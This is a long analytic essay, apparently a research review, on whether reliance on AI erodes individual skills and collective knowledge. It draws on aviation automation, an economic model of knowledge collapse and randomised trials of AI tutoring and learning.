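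A crash in July 2013 showed what can happen when a crew depends on automation that is not doing what they think. Asiana Airlines flight 214 hit a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco in clear weather, and three passengers died. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the pilot had unintentionally switched off automatic airspeed control, and that the crew failed to notice how slow the plane had become. The airline encouraged its pilots to use as much automation as possible. The board concluded that with more manual flying in training, the pilot would probably have noticed the falling speed and added power. It also attributed the crash partly to the complexity of the automation and to Boeing's documentation.

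In January 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration had already urged airlines to have their pilots fly by hand more often. That November it issued a rule that, since 2019, has required airlines to train pilots in simulators to fly departures and arrivals by hand and to fly without reliable airspeed readings. How much the training helps will depend on what pilots practise. In the 747 study, pilots who said their airline's training covered puzzling instrument readings handled the failures no better than the rest, perhaps because they had practised only a few familiar cases.

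### Why the results differed

The tools differed in whether people still needed the skill each one replaced. An adult who has forgotten long division rarely suffers for it, and most drivers who can't find their way without GPS will at worst be late. But if a flight computer fails, a pilot who can't navigate without it could endanger hundreds of people.

How often a tool fails also matters. A tool that fails every week keeps its users in practice, and if a tool never failed, they wouldn't need any. Rare failures are the worst for skill. If a system fails once in 3,000 flights, a pilot who makes 300 flights a year will face a failure about once a decade, and could easily decide that practising for it is a waste of time. But an airline with 300,000 flights a year will face about 100 failures a year.

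For this reason, somebody usually has to require the practice. Schools made children do sums by hand, and regulators have made airlines train pilots to fly without automation. This also weakens the argument from Thamus. Calculators may have done little harm partly because teachers worried about them and kept teaching arithmetic. When people act on a warning and avoid the harm, the warning can look mistaken afterwards. Four tools are too few to show how much each factor mattered.

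### How far the comparison with AI goes

Some of this pattern should carry over to AI. *Is AI making us stupid through cognitive offloading?* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review by Trent Cash and colleagues, who separate learned skills from basic abilities. Learned skills, such as algebra or flying, tend to decay without practice. Basic abilities, such as attention and working memory, change little with practice at a particular task, so they probably won't decline much without it. An accountant who has a chatbot write all her reports may get worse at writing them, but she is unlikely to become less able to think. Cash and colleagues leave open whether heavy AI use in early childhood would be more damaging.

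AI's wider range matters because it includes checking the answer. A shopper with a calculator still knows that three £4 items can't cost £120. If she asks a chatbot, she can hand over the sum, the rough estimate and the decision about whether the answer makes sense. Cockpit automation is the closest precedent. It took over steering, planning and monitoring, and the pilots struggled with the last two.

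Required practice is also harder to arrange for AI users than for pilots. A regulator can list the manoeuvres that a pilot must fly by hand, but nobody could write such a list for reasoning in general. But people get far more everyday practice at reasoning than the 747 pilots got at navigating by radio beacon. Unless they use chatbots for nearly everything, they seem more likely to lose specialised skills than the general ability to reason.

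Chatbots also give reasons for their answers. A calculator displays only a number, so a user with a rough estimate in mind may notice when she has mistyped something. A chatbot can give a wrong number along with a plausible explanation that persuades her to abandon her estimate. Cash and colleagues add that people may later mistake a chatbot's ideas for their own.

But those reasons could also make AI a better teacher than the earlier tools. Socrates also complained that if you question written words, "they always say only one and the same thing". A student who doesn't follow a chatbot's explanation can ask it for another, or ask it to find the mistake in her attempt.

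The history of earlier tools is least useful for judging how AI will affect beginners. Casner and colleagues warn that their reassuring finding about hand-flying depends on pilots having mastered the skill first, and may not hold if airlines train future pilots differently. The one clearly bad result for calculators came from children aged nine or ten. A lawyer who drafted contracts for twenty years before using a chatbot is in much the same position as the 747 pilots, but a trainee who has used one from her first day has no earlier skill to fall back on and may not recognise a bad clause.

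If a trainee learned with AI and never acquired certain skills, comparing her with her past self would show no decline. Researchers would have to compare her with similar trainees who learned without AI, much as they do when they give some students a chatbot and then test everyone without it.

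## An economic model in which better AI advice erodes shared knowledge

When a trainee lawyer never learns to draft contracts, others lose too, because she never writes the note about a tricky clause that would have helped the next trainee. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents an economic model of this wider loss. In the model, the AI gives good advice and people use it sensibly, yet later generations can make worse decisions than they would have without it.

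The model assumes that a good decision requires two kinds of knowledge. An investor needs general knowledge, such as how bonds and shares work, and personal knowledge, such as when she will need the money. Neither is much use without the other. For example, a doctor who has noted all of a patient's symptoms still can't treat a disease she doesn't understand.

People often acquire both kinds of knowledge through the same effort. A programmer who tracks down a rare bug fixes her own system and learns something about the software that would help others. She gets all the benefit of the fix but hardly any of the benefit of writing it up, so the help she could give others doesn't affect how hard she works.

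AI supplies only the personal part, such as which portfolio suits the investor. Books, the internet and older AI tools already relay the general part, and the new AI adds nothing to it. So someone who lets AI make the whole decision is still limited by what people have contributed to the shared stock of knowledge.

### How the model works

People live for one period, and then a new cohort replaces them. Each person estimates two numbers, one for the general part, which is the same for everybody, and one for her personal part. An estimate is right if it is within one unit of the truth. The model measures knowledge as precision, which is one divided by the variance of the error. An estimate is right 68% of the time at precision 1 and 95% of the time at precision 4. G(p) is the chance that an estimate with precision p is right.

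A person's expected payoff is

U = v·G(X) + c·G(X)·G(Y) − e^α/α

Here X is the precision of the general knowledge she inherits, Y is the precision of her personal knowledge, and e is her learning effort. General knowledge is worth v by itself, while personal knowledge is worth nothing without it. Getting both right adds c to the value of general knowledge, where v + c = 1. The last term is the cost of effort, and the cost exponent α > 1 determines how steeply it rises.

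Her personal knowledge has three sources:

Y = s + k·e + A

She starts with precision s, her effort adds to it at the private learning rate k, and the AI's advice has precision A. She keeps learning until a little more effort would cost her as much as it gains her:

e^(α−1) = c·k·G(X)·g(Y)

The left side is the cost of a little more effort. On the right, g(Y) is how much a little more precision would raise her chance of getting the personal part right. g(Y) falls quickly as Y rises, so good AI advice gives her less reason to learn. The benefit also depends on G(X), because personal details are more useful to someone who knows how to apply them. The condition omits what her effort adds to the general stock of knowledge, since her contribution is tiny and only later cohorts benefit from it.

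The next cohort inherits the stock

X′ = 1 / (d + 1/(X + m·e))

where m is the public learning rate times the number of people who share what they learn, so m·e is what the whole cohort adds. The drift variance d measures how much the world changes between cohorts, as new diseases and new financial products appear. If nobody learned anything, X would shrink every period.

### A worked example

Suppose the cost exponent is 2, people start with precision 1 about their own circumstances, and neither kind of knowledge has value alone (so v is 0 and c is 1). Let k be 1, m be 10, d be 0.59 and the starting stock be 1. These numbers are only illustrative, and Acemoglu and colleagues do not fit their model to data.

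Without AI, each person chooses an effort of 0.144. Together, the cohort raises the stock from 1 to 2.44, and drift then reduces it to almost exactly 1, so the next cohort starts with nearly the same stock. Each person has a 68% chance of getting the general part right, a 72% chance of getting the personal part right, and a 49% chance of getting both right.

Suppose people now receive AI advice with precision 3. The precision of their personal knowledge rises to about 4, where learning more hardly helps, so their effort drops to 0.018.

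| Cohort | Stock inherited | Effort | Chance of getting both parts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1.00 | 0.144 | 0.49 |
| 1st with AI | 1.00 | 0.018 | 0.65 |
| 2nd | 0.70 | 0.016 | 0.57 |
| 3rd | 0.57 | 0.015 | 0.52 |
| 4th | 0.50 | 0.014 | 0.50 |
| 5th | 0.47 | 0.014 | 0.48 |
| Long run | 0.41 | 0.013 | 0.45 |

The first cohort does very well because it gets good advice and inherits the knowledge of people who learned without AI. By the fifth cohort, people make slightly worse decisions than people did before AI, but they are still a little better off overall because they save so much effort. The sixth cohort is worse off even after counting the effort it saves.

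A person can't avoid the effects of lost shared knowledge by giving up AI on her own. In the long run, if she refused it while everyone else kept using it, she would get both parts right only 34% of the time instead of 45%, because she would still inherit the depleted stock.

The model doesn't specify how long a cohort lasts. If a cohort is a few years' intake of programmers, the fifth could arrive within a couple of decades, but if it is a human generation, the decline would take about a century. With a drift variance of 0.59 and no learning, the stock would lose 37% of its precision in a single cohort, which might be realistic for a new programming tool but surely isn't for anatomy.

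### Why total collapse needs more elastic effort

In the example, general knowledge declines but never disappears. For it to disappear, people would have to reduce their effort more sharply when the return to learning falls. The elasticity of effort is the percentage by which effort falls when that return falls by 1%. In this model it equals 1/(α−1), so it is 1 in the example. Total collapse requires an elasticity above 4, which means a cost exponent α below 1.25. At an elasticity of 4, a 10% fall in the return to learning would cut effort by about a third.

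The threshold depends on whether, as the stock of knowledge X gets small, the effort people choose shrinks faster than the effort needed to maintain it. Drift destroys knowledge roughly in proportion to X², so when the stock halves, maintaining it takes only a quarter as much effort. The effort people choose shrinks in proportion to X^(1/(2(α−1))), where α is the cost exponent. With an exponent of 2, halving the stock cuts chosen effort by only 29%, so effort soon catches up with what maintenance requires and the decline stops. With an exponent of 1.2, halving the stock cuts chosen effort by 82%, more than the 75% drop in required effort. People then do less than maintenance requires, and their effort covers a smaller share of the requirement as the stock declines.

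When the exponent is below 1.25, the model has a tipping point. A community that starts with more knowledge than the tipping point keeps a high stock, while one that starts with less eventually loses all of it. More accurate AI raises the tipping point, and past a certain accuracy no community can sustain a high stock, however much knowledge it starts with. The long-run stock would then drop suddenly, with no gradual decline as a warning.

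Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, report that within days of the release of the paper presenting the economic model, people on social media were claiming that AI was mathematically guaranteed to destroy human knowledge. They rightly object that collapse depends on elastic effort. But even with an exponent above 1.25, general knowledge declines as AI advice gets more accurate, and it approaches zero as the accuracy grows without limit.

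### Why middling accuracy can be best

Changing only the AI's precision in the example gives the following chances of getting both parts right.

| AI precision | First cohort | Long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no AI) | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.68 | 0.15 |

More accurate AI is always better for the first cohort, but the long-run result is best at a precision of about 1. *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary from the Stone Center, the authors' research centre at MIT, calls this a "sweet spot".

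The peak arises because the gains from accuracy shrink while the losses grow. The first unit of AI precision raises the chance of getting the personal part right from 72% to 85%. Increasing precision from 3 to 10 raises that chance only from 95% to nearly 100%, but cuts the first cohort's effort from 0.018 to 0.0003. Losing general knowledge also hurts more when there is less of it left. The worst result in the table would take dozens of cohorts to arrive, though, so people would have plenty of time to notice.

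Kallel and El Louadi suggest that if effort is not very elastic, the best accuracy is at or near the highest that developers can achieve. That may be true of their simplified version of the model, but it does not always hold for the original. The example has an elasticity of only 1, yet its long-run peak is far below the accuracy that would suit the first cohort.

The model does not show that current AI is already too accurate. Nobody has measured where a real system falls on the model's accuracy scale, and a chatbot that is excellent at tax questions may give poor advice on choosing a school.

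### What if AI adds to general knowledge?

The assumption that AI adds nothing to general knowledge is the hardest to defend. Kallel and El Louadi point to AlphaFold, whose predictions of protein structures are available to every biologist. Acemoglu and colleagues themselves cite an AI search that found faster ways to multiply matrices, and de Neufville notes that models now solve important open problems in mathematics.

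Acemoglu and colleagues consider this possibility in an extension on synthetic data, which AI generates without human learning. They add a fixed amount n to what each cohort contributes, so that X + m·e becomes X + m·e + n. The stock can then never fall to zero, but more accurate advice still discourages learning and lowers it. They conclude that their main results hold as long as synthetic data can't fully replace human knowledge.

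This is right about the direction of the effect, but people also care whether they end up worse off than before AI, and even a small contribution from AI can change that outcome. In the example with AI of precision 3, an n of just 0.05, less than 4% of what people contributed before AI, would return the long-run chance of getting both parts right to its pre-AI level of 0.49. If AI contributed half as much as people used to, the chance would settle at about 0.62. Other numbers would give other break-even points, but the pessimistic result clearly depends on a quantity that the basic model sets to zero.

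There is reason not to dismiss the model on this ground. Acemoglu and colleagues note that AI can generate reliable new knowledge most easily where a machine can check the answer, as in games and formal proofs. No proof checker can establish whether a new way of teaching reading works or whether a drug is safe over twenty years, so people still have to investigate such questions.

The model also assumes that everyone can use the public stock of knowledge without effort, but a proof or a textbook helps only those who can follow it. The mathematicians who can follow an AI's proof today trained for years, mostly without such AI. If later researchers skip that training, AI could keep adding to public knowledge while fewer people are able to use it. The model leaves out this possible loss, so not all of its assumptions are pessimistic.

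### How much would people stop learning?

Total collapse depends on an elasticity that nobody has measured. Kallel and El Louadi propose comparing teams, firms or regions that get AI assistants at different times, and tracking what people contribute to shared repositories and documentation. Researchers would need to separate people who contribute less from people who stop altogether. They would also need to find out whether discussion has ended or just moved somewhere private. That uncertainty is already a problem in interpreting the fall in activity on the programming site Stack Overflow.

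Even a careful study of this kind could mislead, because Kallel and El Louadi define elasticity as the response of effort to AI accuracy, whereas the threshold of 4 applies to the response of effort to the return to learning. In the worked example, AI cuts effort by 87%, but this second elasticity is only 1 because the return to learning also falls by 87%. So if researchers found that programmers had almost stopped contributing after getting an AI assistant, this would be evidence that shared programming knowledge was eroding, but not that it was headed for total collapse.

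The response surely differs between occupations. The Stone Center expects AI to erode knowledge without eliminating it in professions with mandatory training. A surgeon can't skip medical school because an AI gives good advice, but someone who manages her own investments can stop reading about them at any time. A society could lose most of its general knowledge in one field while keeping it in others, and an average across the economy would hide this.

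Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model assumes everyone is identical and learns only for private gain. Real societies include older people who have spent decades acquiring expertise and who teach because they care about their successors or their reputation. Good AI advice gives them little reason to stop teaching. Mathematically, their contribution works like synthetic data, adding a fixed amount to the stock in each period, so it rules out a collapse to zero. By the arithmetic above, a fairly small number of them might prevent most of the harm.

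That is a good objection to the model as it stands, though experienced experts may only postpone the problem. Today's experts were once beginners, and if AI keeps beginners from learning, there may be few such experts in forty years. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a model by Enrique Ide in which firms automate entry-level work and so disrupt how novices learn unwritten know-how from experts. A model with overlapping generations could show how long the older experts would delay the decline, but neither Robbins nor Acemoglu and colleagues provide one.

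Another objection is that people may put the effort they save to use, whereas the model assumes they simply enjoy saving it. A programmer who fixes a bug in five minutes might spend the rest of the afternoon on a harder problem that nobody has solved. Kallel and El Louadi argue that the model's central mechanism would fail if people systematically moved their effort to work that adds to public knowledge. AI could also help the programmer turn a quick fix into clear documentation, so that each hour of effort adds more to public knowledge.

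This is plausible, but studies showing that workers get more done with AI don't establish it. The programmer's employer benefits if she finishes more tickets and gains little if she writes a public guide, so much of the saved time may go to private work. People may also feel pressure to use AI more than any of them would like. *Cognitive Debt* (2026) models how people divide work between themselves and AI. In the model, one person's use of AI raises the average output against which others are judged. That person ignores this harm to the others, much as the programmer ignores how writing up her fix would benefit other people.

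### Blurring AI advice or pooling knowledge

One remedy that Acemoglu and colleagues analyse is to make AI advice deliberately less accurate. A regulator would cap the advice's precision by adding random noise. If a society were already sliding towards collapse, the regulator would first suppress the advice completely until people had rebuilt the stock of general knowledge, then allow it up to the accuracy that is best in the long run.

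The case for such a moratorium rests partly on how the model measures welfare. It averages welfare over an infinite future, so losses during a moratorium of any finite length, such as harm to patients who go without a good diagnosis, have no weight. Even a cap alone would impose a substantial loss on people alive today. In the example, capping precision at 1 would lower the first cohort's chance of getting both parts right from 0.65 to 0.58, to raise that of distant cohorts from 0.45 to 0.52.

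A cap on AI accuracy would also be very hard to enforce. Kallel and El Louadi observe that no developer wants to degrade its own product, that accuracy is difficult to define, and that countries leading in AI would resist an international cap. They think rules for particular professions would be more feasible. For example, a medical school could bar students from using diagnostic AI until they had learned to diagnose without it. This would resemble the rules that make pilots fly by hand, and unlike a cap on everyone's AI, it would leave patients with the best advice available.

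Kallel and El Louadi prefer the original paper's other remedy, which is to pool human knowledge better through open repositories, professional bodies and universities. In the model, this always raises welfare because each person's effort then helps more people. In *Discussion of “AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse” and the geopolitical backdrop*, Fetzer adds that markets reward private predictions far more than checking and replicating results, and calls for public institutions that reward verification.

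Better pooling helps, but the model gives less reason to rely on it than its supporters imply. Pooling multiplies the effort people make, so it does little when they make almost none. In the example, to return the long-run chance of getting both parts right to 0.49, m would have to rise by about 40% with AI of precision 3 and about sixtyfold with AI of precision 10. Acemoglu and colleagues find that in very large communities, the AI accuracy a community can withstand grows only with the logarithm of its size. To withstand twice the accuracy, a community of a thousand would have to grow to roughly a million.

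AI might do some of this pooling by making what people know easier to find. Acemoglu and colleagues add this to the model in another extension and show that general knowledge still vanishes when AI is very accurate, unless pooling improves fast enough as accuracy rises. With a cost exponent of 2, each extra unit of AI precision would have to improve pooling by at least about 65%.

Adding knowledge directly works much better than pooling when AI is very accurate. At precision 10, a fixed contribution of about a tenth of what people used to add would be enough to return the chance to 0.49. This suggests paying some people to do research, write textbooks and answer hard questions, whether or not they need the answers themselves. Kallel and El Louadi also mention rewarding ordinary users for contributing, for example with free access to AI in exchange for data or corrections. These schemes address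 the original problem, that nobody is rewarded for adding to the general stock of knowledge, without making AI less accurate.

### One AI for everyone or many local ones

The knowledge-collapse model takes the AI's accuracy as given, so it leaves out the feedback loop between what people write and what AI is trained on. Several other models focus on this loop. In *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (2026), people can do a task themselves, use AI or skip it. Using AI makes sense for each of them, but its output degrades the data used to train later models. *Generative AI and Data Quality* (2026) also treats bad data as a harm that users impose on others, and recommends taxing AI in a competitive market. If a few companies dominated the industry, they would restrict AI use too much even without a tax, and the best policy would be a subsidy.

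Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse*, model declining human thinking and declining data together, and report a tipping point in how much people rely on AI. However, they place it where their simulated curve changes most steeply, which is weak evidence that a true tipping point exists. They describe the model as conceptual and do not fit it to data.

*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a companion to the knowledge-collapse paper, examines how the loop changes what people believe. In its model, each person starts with one independent piece of evidence about a question. People repeatedly revise their beliefs towards those of the people they listen to, until everyone agrees. Ideally, the belief they settle on would be the simple average of all the original evidence.

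Segregation pulls the group away from that average even without AI. Suppose two-thirds of a town's people live north of a river, and everyone is ten times as likely to be connected to any given person on their own side as to any given person across the river. Northerners give 95% of their attention to each other, while southerners, who are fewer, give 17% of theirs to the north. Northerners hold 67% of the evidence, but their evidence ends up with 78% of the influence on what the town believes.

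The model also includes an AI that learns from everyone's current beliefs and reports a weighted average back to them. Its developers could in principle choose weights that correct the northern bias. But they won't know exactly how segregated the town is or how much each side relies on the AI, so they need weights that help across a wide range of cases. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that such weights exist only if the AI updates slowly enough. An AI that updates quickly learns from beliefs it has just influenced, so it feeds any distortion back before other evidence can dilute it.

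Weighting the training data towards the minority is not a reliable fix either, because it helps only when segregation is moderate. Weighting it too far towards the majority always does harm. In this town, if both sides relied on the AI equally, it would make the consensus worse whenever more than 80% of its training weight was on the north.

The other main result compares one global AI with several local ones. Suppose northerners know about the town's hospital and southerners about its farms. Two local AIs, each trained on the people who know its subject, make beliefs about both subjects more accurate than they would be without AI. If a single global AI replaces them, people's beliefs about at least one subject become less accurate. Giving more weight to northerners improves its answers about the hospital but worsens its answers about farms.

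This result depends on the global AI using the same weights for every subject. A real language model could learn to rely on doctors for medicine and on farmers for soil, and to that extent it would behave like a collection of local AIs. The model also gives local AIs a large advantage by assuming that each trains only on well-informed people and that those people rely on it most. A local AI trained on a town's rumours would do worse. The slow-updating result seems more relevant to current chatbots, because even a chatbot that relied on the right people for each subject would have trouble if those people had got their latest opinions from it.

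## Experiments on learning, memory and persistence

To test whether AI keeps beginners from learning, most researchers assign people at random to practise with or without it, then take the AI away and give everyone the same test. Random assignment is meant to make the groups differ only in whether they had AI. If people chose for themselves, the AI users might be busier than the others, or worse at the task.

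Testing participants without AI is just as important. Chen and Yu (2025), in *An Experimental Study on the Impact of AI Use on Cognitive Abilities*, registered a trial to find out whether relying on AI affects independent performance. In the trial, 300 people may use a language model on a set of cognitive tasks while 300 others work alone. The AI group never works alone in the public plan, so the trial can measure how much AI helps with the tasks, but not how using it affects people's performance without it.

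### Fractions and reading comprehension

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, by Grace Liu and colleagues, describes three experiments with 1,222 Americans recruited online. In the first, 354 people worked through 12 fraction problems that got steadily harder, such as (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5. About half had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had already given it each problem and its solution, so a user only had to type "answer?" to get the solution. The researchers then removed the sidebar and gave everyone three more problems to solve alone. People could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on getting answers right, so the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

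The other two experiments followed the same plan, one with fractions again and one with reading comprehension.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved version | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

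The 17-point gap in the first version is probably much too large. Liu and colleagues wanted to leave out people who couldn't do fractions, so they dropped anyone who had solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. But someone who couldn't do fractions could still pass by copying from GPT-5. This rule and an attention check removed 43 of the 163 people who worked alone and only 6 of the 191 who had AI.

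A rough calculation shows that, in an extreme case, the selection flaw alone could have produced nearly the whole gap. The calculation assumes that the AI group contained the same share of weak people, that those who stayed in solved none of the test problems, and that AI had no effect on anybody. The AI group would then have solved 56% of the problems, almost exactly what it did solve.

In the improved version, people took a short pretest before anyone had AI, and the researchers dropped those who solved none of the problems. They lost similar shares of both groups, 12% and 13%. They also gave the people without AI a sidebar of worked examples and removed it before the test, in case the sudden change of screen itself put people off. The gap in the share of problems solved shrank to 6 percentage points, or about a fifth of a problem out of three. It was still larger than chance would easily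 produce, and it held up among the 283 people who had solved every pretest problem. The difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance. The best-controlled of the three experiments therefore supports the claim about performance in the paper's title better than the claim about persistence.

It's also unclear whether the AI users got worse or just missed some practice. One of the three test problems was identical to a practice problem, and another reused part of it. People who had worked out (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5 a few minutes earlier had an advantage over people who had copied the answer. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have needed a group that spent the ten minutes on something unrelated, and that group might well have done as badly as the AI users. Missed practice matters to someone learning fractions, but it is less serious than a loss of ability.

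The reading experiment is harder to explain in this way because none of its test questions repeated a practice question. Each question gave two short texts and asked how the author of one would respond to the other. Participants answered five questions with or without AI, then three without it. Those who had used AI solved fewer of the last three and skipped more. Answers given in under five seconds counted as skips because that is too little time to read the texts. This experiment is the better evidence that AI makes people less willing to try, but it had 168 participants and only one pretest question to check whether the groups were equally able.

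### Did asking for hints protect people?

After the improved fraction experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly used the AI to get answers, 27% said they had asked it for hints or clarification, and 12% said they hadn't used it. The answer-seekers later solved 65% of the test problems, while the hint-seekers solved 76%, which was about the same as people who never had AI.

People decided for themselves how to use the AI, so these results don't show that getting answers does harm and getting hints doesn't. The 12% who ignored the AI solved 89% of the test problems, while the group that never had AI solved 77%. Both groups had done the practice problems by themselves, so AI help can't explain the difference. More likely, people who ignore an AI that could give them the answers are unusually able or motivated. The same could be true, to a lesser degree, of people who ask for hints.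 Liu and colleagues report that all of these groups had done about equally well on the pretest, but three easy problems can't reveal much about ability, let alone motivation.

To learn whether hints protect people, researchers have to decide by lot who gets hints and who gets answers.

### Programmers learning a new tool

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied something closer to learning on the job. They had 52 programmers learn Trio, a Python library that lets a program do several things at once. None had used it before. Everyone got up to 35 minutes for two coding tasks, and half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution on request. All then took a quiz without AI.

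The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, a skill programmers need to supervise AI-written code. People without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which is probably how they learned. Four of them ran out of time before finishing, whereas everyone with AI finished.

The AI group didn't save a significant amount of time either, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes composing their questions. Current coding agents need far less conversation than the 2024 model in this trial, so they would presumably save more time. Shen and Tamkin expect people using them to learn even less.

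The participants had little reason to learn. Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, says they knew a quiz was coming. But they were told to work as fast as they could, and they were paid $150 whatever they scored. A programmer who will have to maintain the code next month has more reason to understand it.

Shen and Tamkin also used the screen recordings to sort the AI users into six styles. Four people who only asked for code and pasted it in averaged 39% on the quiz. Two who had the AI write the code and then asked it questions about the code averaged 86%. Each style had only two to seven people, who chose it themselves, so these scores are weak evidence for the advice on how to use AI that has been drawn from them. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) also treats the comparison of styles as only descriptive, though it treats the average effect as causal.

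In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In another, about a quarter did so despite a stricter warning. Shen and Tamkin had to switch to another recruitment platform and check screen recordings before they had a group that worked without AI. Trials that simply ask people not to use AI may therefore understate its effects, because some of the people in the "no AI" group have used it.

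### Memory after six weeks

In *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, Barcaui had 120 business students in Brazil prepare a ten-minute presentation on a topic in artificial intelligence, half of them with ChatGPT and half without any AI. Forty-five days later he gave them a surprise multiple-choice test. The ChatGPT group got 57.5% right and the others 68.5%.

The trial has several weaknesses. Only 85 of the 120 students took the test, and nobody monitored whether the group without AI avoided it. The test covered all the topics evenly, although Barcaui had assigned each student only one. Students were not tested straight after the presentations, so it is unclear whether the ChatGPT users forgot faster or learned less to begin with. The paper's forgetting curves fall more steeply for the ChatGPT group, but Barcaui drew them by assuming that everybody started at 100%.

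Much of the gap seems to come from how long people studied. The ChatGPT users studied for 3.2 hours on average and the others for 5.8, and adjusting for this reduces the gap from 11 points to 6.5. Guessing would score 20% on a test with five options per question. Above that level, the ChatGPT users scored about 12 points per hour of study and the others about 8, though the first few hours usually teach the most. A student with three exams in one week might reasonably accept a lower score in exchange for less study time, as long as she knew she was making that trade.

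Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun compared chatbots with web search, a more realistic alternative for most adults than a library database. People read up on a topic using one or the other, then wrote advice for a friend without either. Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI making us stupid?*, report that the chatbot users spent less time learning and wrote shorter, less distinctive advice, which others rated as less helpful. In some of these experiments, Dolan notes, both groups received exactly the same facts, so the chatbot's summary hadn't left anything important out. Piecing the facts together from several pages seems to have helped people learn them better.

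Psychologists use the term "desirable difficulties" for obstacles that make learning harder but more lasting. Trying to recall a fact is harder than rereading it and feels less productive, but people remember the fact for longer. A chatbot that summarises ten pages removes the tedious part of research, including some of the effort that helps people learn.

### Brain recordings

The most publicized study is *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They had 54 people write short essays while wearing caps that recorded their brains' electrical activity. One group used ChatGPT, one used a search engine and one used neither. Over three sessions, the ChatGPT group showed the weakest connectivity, a measure of how closely signals from different parts of the brain are linked. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users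 couldn't correctly quote from the essay they had just handed in, compared with two of the 18 people in each of the other groups.

People's brains do less when a task is easier, and it isn't surprising that they can't quote sentences they didn't write, so neither result is evidence of damage. New Scientist described research showing that over-reliance on AI while learning "reduces brain connectivity", which readers could easily take to mean a lasting change. The recordings from those three sessions show brain activity during the writing.

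Only a fourth session could show lasting effects. Eighteen people came back, and those who had been using ChatGPT now wrote without it. Their brain connectivity was weaker than that of people who had written unaided all along. Kosmyna and colleagues took this as a sign of "cognitive debt", a harm that builds up as people let AI do their thinking.

Vitomir Kovanovic and Rebecca Marrone, education researchers at the University of South Australia, offered a simpler explanation. The unaided writers had already practised three times, and their connectivity had risen as they got used to the task, while the former ChatGPT users were writing unaided for the first time. For a fair comparison, Kosmyna and colleagues would have needed to give the former ChatGPT users three unaided sessions too. A published comment by Milan Stankovic and colleagues raised further problems, including the small sample,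 the analysis of the recordings, and inconsistencies in the reporting of results.

These objections seem decisive against the claim about debt, which rests on nine people who switched away from ChatGPT. The study adds little to the trials that tested what people had learned.

### A plain chatbot and a guarded tutor

In autumn 2023, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues ran a randomised trial with nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey, reported in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic and the students then practised. Some classes had only their books and notes. Others also had either a plain GPT-4 chatbot, which could give them answers, or a guarded version, which was instructed to give hints without giving away the answer. Teachers had supplied the guarded version with correct solutions and common mistakes. All the students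 then sat a closed-book exam without laptops.

| What students had while practising | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 28% | 32% |
| Plain chatbot | 42% | 27% |
| Guarded tutor | 65% | 32% |

The widely quoted 17% drop in exam scores is the relative difference between 32 and 27. That is a moderate loss, and only on material that made up about 15% of the term's mathematics. The students who suffered it, those with the plain chatbot, did not think they had learned less than their classmates, so they had no reason to change how they used it. Those with the guarded tutor thought they had done significantly better on the exam when they hadn't.

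When Bastani and colleagues repeatedly asked the plain chatbot for the answers to the practice problems, it was right only 51% of the time, whereas the guarded tutor had been given the solutions. Students with the plain chatbot might therefore have done worse because it taught them wrong methods. The researchers checked this by matching each exam problem to its practice counterpart. Students did not do significantly worse on exam problems where the chatbot had tended to reason wrongly about the counterpart. Their most common message to the chatbot was "What is the answer?", so copying is the likelier explanation.

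The fraction experiments support this interpretation, because GPT-5 had the correct solutions and its users still did worse afterwards. Better models have removed the errors, but this has also made copying their answers more reliable.

The guarded tutor avoided the harm. Students more than doubled their practice scores with it, but they did no better on the exam than students who had worked from a textbook.

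### Trials in which AI tutoring worked

Greg Kestin and colleagues at Harvard published a much better result in 2025. In an introductory physics course with 194 students, half studied a topic at home with a GPT-4 tutor while the other half covered it in class, and the next week they swapped. The typical student learned more than twice as much with the tutor, in less time. This is impressive because experienced teachers ran the class and had students solve problems in groups, a method that usually beats lecturing.

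The Harvard team had written step-by-step solutions into the tutor's instructions and told it to reveal only one step at a time. Students took the test right after each lesson, without the tutor, so the gain was in their own understanding. But the test measured only what they understood that day, and nobody knows whether they remembered the physics any better a month later. The trial covered two topics, and its participants were students who had got into Harvard.

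A World Bank trial in Nigeria involved students with far fewer advantages. Martín De Simone and colleagues offered first-year senior secondary students in Benin City six weeks of after-school English sessions with Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot that ran on GPT-4. Teachers guided the sessions, and students then took a pen-and-paper test, so they could not have used AI. Those offered the programme scored 0.23 standard deviations higher in English, enough to lift an average student above about 59% of the comparison group.

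The World Bank equated the programme's overall gains with one and a half to two years of ordinary schooling. That figure is large partly because students there usually learn little in a year. More seriously, the comparison group had no after-school sessions. Students in the programme had Copilot, a teacher and weeks of extra English, so the trial can't show how much the chatbot contributed. It does show that a programme built around an ordinary chatbot can leave students better at working without one.

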